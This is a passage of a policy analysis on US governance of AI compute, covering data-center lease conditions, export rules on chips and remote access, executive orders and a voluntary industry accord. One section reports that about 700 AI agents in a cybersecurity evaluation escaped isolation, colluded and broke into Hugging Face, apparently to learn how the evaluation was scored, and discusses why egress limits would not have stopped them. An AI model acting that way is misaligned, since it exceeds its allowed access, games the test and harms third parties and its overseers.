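These export measures did little about data centers inside the United States. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), signed on January 14, directed the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to find at least three sites each, if possible, where companies could build frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay the full cost, own the buildings and lease the land. They were to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

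The order defined a frontier data center as one that could, in a reasonable time, develop a model about as good or as large as the best then available. Because it set no number of chips or operations, the definition would not have gone out of date as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP does, but officials would have had to judge each site.

Applicants had to propose security measures, including controls on staff and on materials entering the site, and the Secretaries would weigh them when choosing the winners. Where the law allowed, the leases would then require each company to:

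- follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that covered its equipment, data and model weights
- sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on research and evaluations of the models at the site
- report who had financed the project, and limit the role of any investor whom the Secretaries considered a security risk
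- cooperate in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security

The Secretary of Defense also had to issue regulations within a year to protect the computing hardware on military land. The regulations would have included appropriate FedRAMP High standards and penalties for violations. The Secretary of Energy was to impose much the same requirements on Department of Energy sites, as far as the law allowed.

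The memorandum had to cover any model developed, run or stored at the site. A cloud company that leased the land would therefore have had to arrange access to its customers' models, which providers normally avoid. No model had to pass a test. The institute could look for dangers and tell others about them, but the order gave it no power to stop a model's release.

The Departments of Defense and Energy would have enforced the terms as landlords, and the institute would have tested the models. The order left the penalties to the leases and later regulations. At worst, a company could have lost its lease and, with it, the use of a data center that had cost it billions of dollars. But the government wanted the data centers quickly, so it would have been slow to evict anyone.

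### What conditions can and cannot do

Security conditions have a firmer legal basis than the government's other attempts to impose duties on compute providers. ECRA expressly lets Commerce require licenses for exports of controlled items, so Commerce can also set conditions for granting them. It does not have to read broadly an emergency power meant for foreign threats or the Defense Production Act of 1950. ECRA also exempts these rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment before issuing them. BIS put the 2024 data center program into effect the day it published the rule, while Commerce has never finalized the cloud identity checks it proposed eight months earlier.

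The quick procedure gave outsiders no formal chance to point out mistakes in the 2024 program before it took effect, and a later administration can use the same procedure to remove the program.

The government also has leverage when it controls something scarce. A foreign data center that needs American chips may agree to inspections by US officials, who would otherwise have no right to enter. Egan and Heim had pointed out that nobody can recall a chip after export, but an operator that wants newer chips has a reason to keep the promises it made about earlier ones. Federal land gives the government less leverage, because a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land.

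The main weakness of security conditions is that they bind only companies that apply for an export license or a federal lease. A developer that trains its models in a data center on private land in Texas and keeps the weights there needs neither. The Diffusion Rule made far more companies apply by requiring export licenses worldwide, but it could not cover a purely domestic business. To impose security duties on that developer, the government would need a statute that applies whether or not a company seeks a license or lease.

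Under the 2024 program, security conditions could also lapse without anyone deciding they were unnecessary. If BIS stopped requiring a license to send certain chips to a country, approved data centers there no longer had to meet the conditions attached to those chips, even if the risk of theft had not changed.

The strongest foreign objection was to how the Diffusion Rule grouped countries. Poland and Portugal are American allies in NATO, but BIS put them in the same group as countries with no defense ties to the United States. Morrison Foerster reports that partners and allies protested alongside the industry. BIS could answer that a country's allocation was only a default. A government could double it by signing an agreement with the United States, and a company could exceed it by meeting the security baseline. This is a fair answer to a company that needs a few thousand more chips, but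 a less satisfactory one to a government whose neighbor needs no allocation.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that new export restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade and other negotiations. Using them as leverage would make security conditions less reliable, because an administration could relax them in exchange for concessions unrelated to security.

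Large companies would also have found the conditions easier to meet. A company with hundreds of security staff and existing FedRAMP approvals could spread the cost over many data centers, while a new cloud company would have to pay for the same documents and inspections for a single site. Universal status was especially useful to companies that already operated worldwide. The exception for small orders helped firms that wanted a few racks of chips, but not those trying to grow into rivals of Microsoft or Amazon.

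Executive Order 14141 addressed the advantage of large companies more directly. The Departments of Defense and Energy were to choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified group applied, and to help such groups prepare their bids. Companies with data centers on federal sites also had to plan to offer spare computing power to startups on equal terms. These provisions might have reduced that advantage, but smaller organizations would still have had to finance a frontier data center.

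### How the three measures ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, which aimed to speed up permits for data centers. The new order kept the plan to offer federal land but dropped the duties to protect model weights and cooperate with evaluations. The Secretary of Defense would have had to issue the hardware regulations about six months later. The Departments of Defense and Energy can still write security terms into their own leases, but Executive Order 14141 no longer requires them to.

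On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive." It did not then carry out the rulemaking needed to remove the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

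Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. An agency must send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to cancel it. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) rejected that argument in May. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the blanket promise not to enforce had suspended the licensing and reporting duties for everyone. It concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

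The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that shipped chips without a required license in June 2025 could in theory have faced a penalty as late as June 2030. Its reliance on the department's own announcement would have been a good defense, but weaker protection than a change in the regulations.

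BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same interim final rule that introduced controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed the control on model weights and several of the license exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing, and its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology still apply worldwide. BIS therefore removed the conditions for storing advanced weights abroad without ever having enforced them.

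The data center program is the most likely of the three measures to remain in effect. BIS created it through a separate final rule in 2024, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule did not by itself abolish it. Morrison Foerster's summary of the rescission does not list the program among the parts BIS removed. It is less clear whether the program has returned to its 2024 form or kept the universal and national versions from 2025. Pillsbury had expected that a rescission could restore the regulations in place just before the Diffusion Rule. That would return the program to its 2024 form, with conditions set site by site and no fixed allocations.

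An approved operator cannot count on keeping its status. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end the approvals it had given to Samsung's and SK hynix's chip factories in China under the older part of the program. This was a change of policy, and BIS did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions of its approval.

Even so, more data centers may now want approval, because the November 2026 rule added license requirements for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. If the 2024 terms are back in force, a locally owned data center in Malaysia could avoid the wait for individual licenses by giving BIS its customer list and admitting American inspectors.

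## Voluntary commitments and cybersecurity orders, 2025 to 2026

Export licenses let the government set security terms for data centers abroad. For AI security at home, the Trump administration relied mostly on instructions to its own agencies and promises from AI companies. None of the measures in this section imposed a duty on a company because it supplied computing power.

### The AI Action Plan and the cyber strategy

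On July 23, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order on federal land, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations for federal agencies. One was for defense, intelligence and standards officials to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Those centers would serve the military and intelligence agencies, so a commercial cloud company would have to meet the standards only if it wanted their business. The plan also called for keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of American AI infrastructure and for helping developers defend themselves against hackers and disloyal employees.

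For critical infrastructure, the plan proposed a center led by the Department of Homeland Security where companies and agencies would share warnings about AI-related threats. The department would also publish guidance on fixing weaknesses in AI systems. Hospitals and power companies would not have to join the center or follow the guidance. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies the plan as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector.

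The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy lists data centers among the infrastructure the country should harden, along with power grids, water utilities and hospitals. It also promises to streamline cybersecurity regulation, which officials considered a costly checklist. This approach relies on owners to spend more on security voluntarily, even though the public bears much of the harm when a utility's systems fail.

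### Whom Executive Order 14409 addresses

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives commands only to federal officials and bodies.

| Subject | Who must act | What private companies must do |
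|---|---|---|
| Defense of military and national security systems | The Secretary of Defense and a committee on national security systems | Nothing |
| Defense of civilian federal systems, and security tools for states and infrastructure operators | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Nothing, though operators may receive tools |
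| A clearinghouse for software flaws | The Secretary of the Treasury, with other agencies | Nothing, though they may take part |
| Grants and hiring for cybersecurity | The federal budget and personnel offices | Nothing |
| Tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and early access to the strongest models | The Secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, with other agencies | Nothing, though developers may take part |
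| Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers | The Attorney General | Obey criminal laws that already applied |

The order directs CISA to issue "Binding Operational Directives," but those directives bind civilian federal agencies. A cloud company has to follow them only if it runs systems for such an agency.

The tools for infrastructure operators could include access to advanced AI models. The order names possible recipients such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which can rarely afford large security teams. However, the order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that it was unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services or for the clearinghouse, for which the Treasury had made no specific budget request.

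### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

Suppose two AI developers scan the same hospital software and find the same dangerous flaw. Without coordination, the software's maker gets two reports and may waste time sorting them out. If the maker publishes a patch before hospitals are ready to install it, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. A clearinghouse could assign the scan to one developer, check the result and warn hospitals when the patch is ready.

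The order does not require either developer to report the flaw or any hospital to install the patch. A large cloud company would be especially useful because it can update shared software for thousands of customers at once, but it does not have to join. The Congressional Research Service also warned that sensitive information about models and threats could attract hackers once it is collected in federal systems.

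### Early access for up to 30 days

The best-known provision of Executive Order 14409 concerns "covered frontier models." The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, identified such models by the computation used in training. The classified test avoids the weaknesses of a fixed FLOP threshold, but outsiders cannot check how officials apply it.

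The order describes a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government choose the partners who will have early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

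The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, not the public. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on September 30, government access could begin as early as August 31. But "up to" sets no minimum, so two days of access would also be allowed. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* noted that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' privileged access may last. A developer and the government could therefore keep a model from the public indefinitely.

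The order's cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions seem mainly meant to protect the developer's model while officials have access to it. They set no security standard for the developer or for the cloud company that stores the weights.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The Service saw similar gaps in the new framework because developers might decline to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers.

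### What the order rules out

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. President Trump could hardly have imposed one in that section because, as Just Security pointed out, the order names no statute that would support a licensing system, and courts would quickly have blocked one without such support. Executive Order 13984, by contrast, relied on IEEPA.

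The clause prevents agencies from citing Section 3 as authority to require a license, but it does not stop them from requiring one under another law. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the Department of Commerce could still use its export control powers on an AI model, which it did ten days later.

The order does not mention cloud services, data centers or computing clusters. A company such as Google could take part as an AI developer, and an operator of critical infrastructure could join the clearinghouse, but the order imposes no duties on companies for renting out chips. It does not require compute providers to identify customers, report large training runs or cut off attackers.

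NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, is more directly relevant to compute providers. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. This could involve sharing information, testing defenses together or giving technical help. This memorandum too is an instruction to officials, and a data center owner can decline the help.

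### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

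- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them

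The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The text contains no penalties, and President Trump called it "morally binding."

The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reported that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but that neither company signed. Oracle and CoreWeave, which also rent computing power to leading AI developers, did not sign either.

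Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, made no promise. Google's promise covers the frontier models it trains and deploys, but not the customers who rent its chips, and the four layers include no checks on who those customers are. The accord might affect cloud companies indirectly if an auditor insisted on inspecting the data center where a signatory keeps its models.

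The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced dates, which appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column of the table below is an inference from the wording.

| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider tell whether a company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
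| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Only if the company gives details |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Not without seeing the standards |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Hardly, because a company can aim for a meeting and not hold it |

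The auditors' work itself has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep the promise even if the auditor took two years to report. The companies also decide what counts as a minimum standard. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### The case for voluntary terms

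Voluntary terms can be agreed quickly. According to Stan, the accord grew out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Commerce, by contrast, has worked on its rule for foreign cloud customers since 2021 without finishing it. The comparison is a little unfair to regulation, because BIS has put binding export rules into effect within days of filing them, and a one-page text without penalties takes much less drafting than the cloud rule or the export rules.

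Cooperation is a better argument, because officials testing an unreleased model need the model itself and help from people who understand it. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the results of their own safety tests, whereas a developer that joins the 2026 framework lets the government run tests. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to work more closely with security agencies, though they might also face closer questioning about their training data and safety tests.

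Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The article described the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies, as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, with some questions still open.

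Even supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Whether the terms are really voluntary

Critics say that the government has made cooperation compulsory in practice. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, set out this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner relied on a sequence of events in the summer of 2026:

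- On June 12, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access.
- On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were.
- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

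In Conner's view, the steps together have the effect of a licensing system, although no single step creates one. The government decides which models need review, who can use them early and when the public can have them. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its customers overnight will treat an official request as mandatory.

The Anthropic case also shows that a rule about foreigners can affect all users. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic may have closed the model to everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Cloud companies had raised the same difficulty about identity checks.

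OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of government review becoming the "long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* had called the framework a de facto mandatory license before the events Conner described.

The central complaint is the lack of legal safeguards. A licensing system created by Congress would normally set a public standard and let a company denied a license ask a court to review the decision. The 2026 framework has a classified test and unpublished terms, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, added that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.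 Export controls offer little protection because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's actions from most of the usual court review of agency decisions.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagined the government accepting one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other's. Conner accepted that the controls on Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. But Anthropic and the Department of Defense had been in a legal dispute since February over the department's attempt to designate the company a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, the public cannot tell whether such controls are meant for security or retaliation.

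Just Security instead attributed the companies' cooperation to the benefits for large developers, which help write the rules, gain official status as trusted partners and make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming a trusted partner.

Conner's argument is persuasive about the release of the most capable models. One company suffered a severe restriction, and two weeks later a competitor delayed its own launch and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The argument is weaker for the accord, since Microsoft and Amazon could attend the White House lunch without signing. It is weaker still for compute providers, because the summer's requests concerned who could use a model, not who could rent the chips. The government could put similar pressure on cloud companies,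 which need export licenses for their foreign data centers and want federal contracts, but these events do not show it doing so.

### How a promise can gain legal force

A voluntary promise can become enforceable without a new statute. For example, a fictional company, Alder Cloud, might announce that an independent auditor tests its security every year but never hire one.

If a federal agency had written the annual audit into its contract with Alder Cloud, the company would be in breach, and the agency could end the contract. If Alder Cloud also knowingly hid the breach while billing the government, it could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, plus penalties. Agencies have a reason to write such terms because NSPM-11 directs national security officials to make sure the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. But the terms often cover only the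 services a company sells to the government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act even if Alder Cloud had no federal contracts. The FTC can pursue deceptive business practices, including false statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A customer choosing where to store valuable data would probably care whether anyone had tested the security. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, and violating that order can lead to large fines.

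CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had subpoenaed both developers. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a commentary on the investigation, Brinsa (2026) argued that it could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. The December deadlines make this more plausible for the accord, because a company's announcement that it has hired an auditor is a statement of fact and is easier to prove false than a statement that it "aims" to hold a board meeting.

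The FTC would probably find it harder to act against a provider merely for renting servers to an attacker. In 2024, the FTC penalized the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chair, dissented, as Zweifel-Keegan noted in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson argued that punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. A rented server is an even more general tool. The task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines also has a vice chair named Andrew Ferguson.

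Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A cloud company that never signed the accord cannot break it, and a signatory's lawyers will prefer vague wording.

The third route is a negligence lawsuit. A hospital that lost data after a break-in at Alder Cloud would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Courts often look at industry practice when deciding what care is reasonable. If most large providers hired outside auditors, the hospital could use that as evidence, even against a provider that had made no commitments.

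However, industry practice does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs did not carry radios, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise find the accord's four layers inadequate.

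Negligence law is less helpful to someone attacked from a rented server. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, the victim has no contract with the provider, and a judgment comes years after the damage.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Two events in 2026 help test whether duties on compute providers would have made a difference. No such duty was in force, so the conclusions about both are inferences.

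In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

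Identity checks would not have helped, because OpenAI's cloud providers already know who their customer is. The checks proposed in 2024 also would not have applied to an American company.

Monitoring might have helped if the provider had known that the evaluation machines should not connect to the internet, because outgoing traffic would then have been a warning sign. Without that knowledge, the traffic could have looked like ordinary use of a finished model, and classifiers built to detect training would not have flagged it.

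Limits on outgoing data, which RAND recommends against the theft of model weights, would probably not have stopped the agents either. The limit of 1 megabyte per second in the earlier example still left room for thousands of text conversations. If each of the 700 agents had sent 200 bytes per second, their combined traffic would have been:

700 agents × 200 bytes per second = 140,000 bytes per second

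That is 14% of the limit. A network with no route to the internet would have been a much better defense, and setting one up for an evaluation is mainly the developer's job.

A provider with a duty to cut off dangerous activity could have stopped the agents by suspending the machines, but only after someone had noticed the attack. If the provider could not tell which machines were involved, it might have had to interrupt OpenAI's other work too.

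The accord addresses this kind of event much more directly than customer checks do, because the first layer of controls is meant to keep models from hacking into other systems. Prosecution is less promising. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but Zweifel-Keegan doubted that criminal hacking laws cover an autonomous agent's actions as easily as consumer protection law does.

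California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The case may show whether a court will set a standard where Congress has not. The accord would be weak evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done in July, because the companies signed it two months later.

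### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

The second event was a wave of attacks by human criminals. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the attacks had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

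Identity checks would have applied only to attackers who opened new accounts with American cloud companies, and the methods of evasion that NSTAC described would still have worked. The checks would not have covered buyers of resold access to a commercial model, because such access is not IaaS. A rule limited to frontier-scale customers would have covered almost no one involved.

Monitoring for abuse would probably have done more. Without reading a customer's files, a provider can notice that a newly rented server is probing thousands of outside systems, and it can shut the server down whether the customer is American or foreign. The attacker can then rent another, perhaps within minutes, so a duty to cut off users works better if providers share warning signs. This approach is close to the abuse-deterrence program that Commerce offered in 2024 as an alternative to identity checks.

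The British agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. If so, potential victims' own defenses matter more than anything a compute provider could do. Executive Order 14409 offers help with those defenses, through the clearinghouse and the security tools for small hospitals, banks and utilities, but does not require these institutions to accept it.

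## Vetting remote users of exported chips, 2025 to November 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, BIS used export law to make customer checks binding for data centers outside the United States that use advanced American chips. It did this in four steps and had to work around two of its own legal opinions. Commerce never finished its rule on foreign cloud customers, and the White House accord of September 2026 did not cover customers who rent chips.

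### Why renting a chip was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that the export regulations do not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations control goods, software and technical information. A customer who rents a processor receives none of these, because the chip stays where it is and only the customer's data and results travel. BIS took the same view of software that a foreign customer used on an American server but could not download.

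These opinions became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia then needed a license to deliver 1,000 of its best chips to a company in Shanghai, but the same company could rent 1,000 in Malaysia or Virginia without anyone needing a license. Egan and Heim designed their 2023 plan around this gap. In the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Representative Michael Lawler, who sponsored a House-passed bill on remote access, calls the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

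Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how the two kinds of access can overlap. It sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself, which would break the export rules. Under the 2009 and 2014 opinions, the rental business alone needed no license.

### Guidance and license conditions

On May 13, 2025, the day Commerce said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies. It warned that a supplier might need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud company that planned to use them for such training. The warning applied only if the supplier also knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few suppliers know how a model will be used before it is trained, so the statement affected only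 a small part of the rental business.

In separate guidance on avoiding diversion, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed checks for new customers and for cloud companies. A supplier should find out when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order. A company founded after October 2022 deserves a closer look because someone may have created it to get around the controls imposed that month.

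Guidance does not create new duties, but a company that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim later that it suspected nothing. By February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) was advising data centers that the government expected them to vet their customers in exchange for access to controlled chips.

In January 2026, BIS turned that expectation into a condition of some licenses. It had previously presumed that it would refuse to license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Under a final rule effective January 15, it now reviews these applications case by case. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions:

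- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there.
- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could have sent up to 200,000 to China and Macau. Mayer Brown (2026) adds that exporters must identify any remote end users their customers have in listed countries of concern.

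The KYC condition sets a goal but lets the buyer decide most of the method. BIS will also struggle to inspect a Chinese cloud company's customer files, so its main leverage is that the buyer will want another license. Even so, a Chinese cloud company that accepted H200s on these terms had a firmer duty to vet its users than a cloud company in Virginia, where the rule proposed in 2024 was still not final.

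The third step concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at its offices in other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, to another part of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it became unclear whether the government would still enforce the requirement it had moved.

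BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the license requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) says the requirement had remained fully in force throughout. But many chips seem to have been shipped without licenses, and an industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the loophole "a HUGE problem" because it had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

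The May 2026 guidance applied to Chinese companies that acquired chips. If a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese company, the 2009 and 2014 opinions still seemed to protect the arrangement. BIS had promised a year earlier to replace the Diffusion Rule, but had not done so as of June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### What section 744.24 requires

The fourth step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. The bureau made the license requirement depend on what the chips are for, without redefining renting as an export.

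A company needs a license to export advanced chips, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that gives a company headquartered in China "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power." Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered there. BIS will decide applications case by case.

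The same test applies to companies from Macau and from every country under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 such countries in January 2025, including Russia, Iran, Haiti and Lebanon. Chinese companies rent the most computing power of the group, so the examples below use Chinese customers.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the 2024 cloud proposal. If a new company in Malaysia with no announced customers orders 5,000 chips, a seller that never asks who will use them cannot count on ignorance as a defense.

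The seller is judged by what it knew at the time of the transaction, but a license can also be required after the sale. If a data center abroad starts supplying a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license. Export law treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, so signing a rental contract can trigger the requirement even if the chips stay where they are. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale.

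This part of the rule makes customer checks a continuing duty. An operator cannot tell whether it needs a license unless it knows where its customers are headquartered and who ultimately owns them. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" that covers any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

Export law usually ignores American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign-made product's value. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS has also closed off this exception under section 744.24 for companies that know about the prohibited use, so they cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server.

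Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. Renting out older chips, or a small number of advanced ones, still requires no license under the new section.

### How much computing crosses the threshold

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the measure of chip power behind the Diffusion Rule's national limits. At about 15,800 TPP for each Nvidia H100, the threshold comes to:

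12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second without the sparsity shortcut, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At that TPP, four racks would stay below the threshold and a fifth would cross it.

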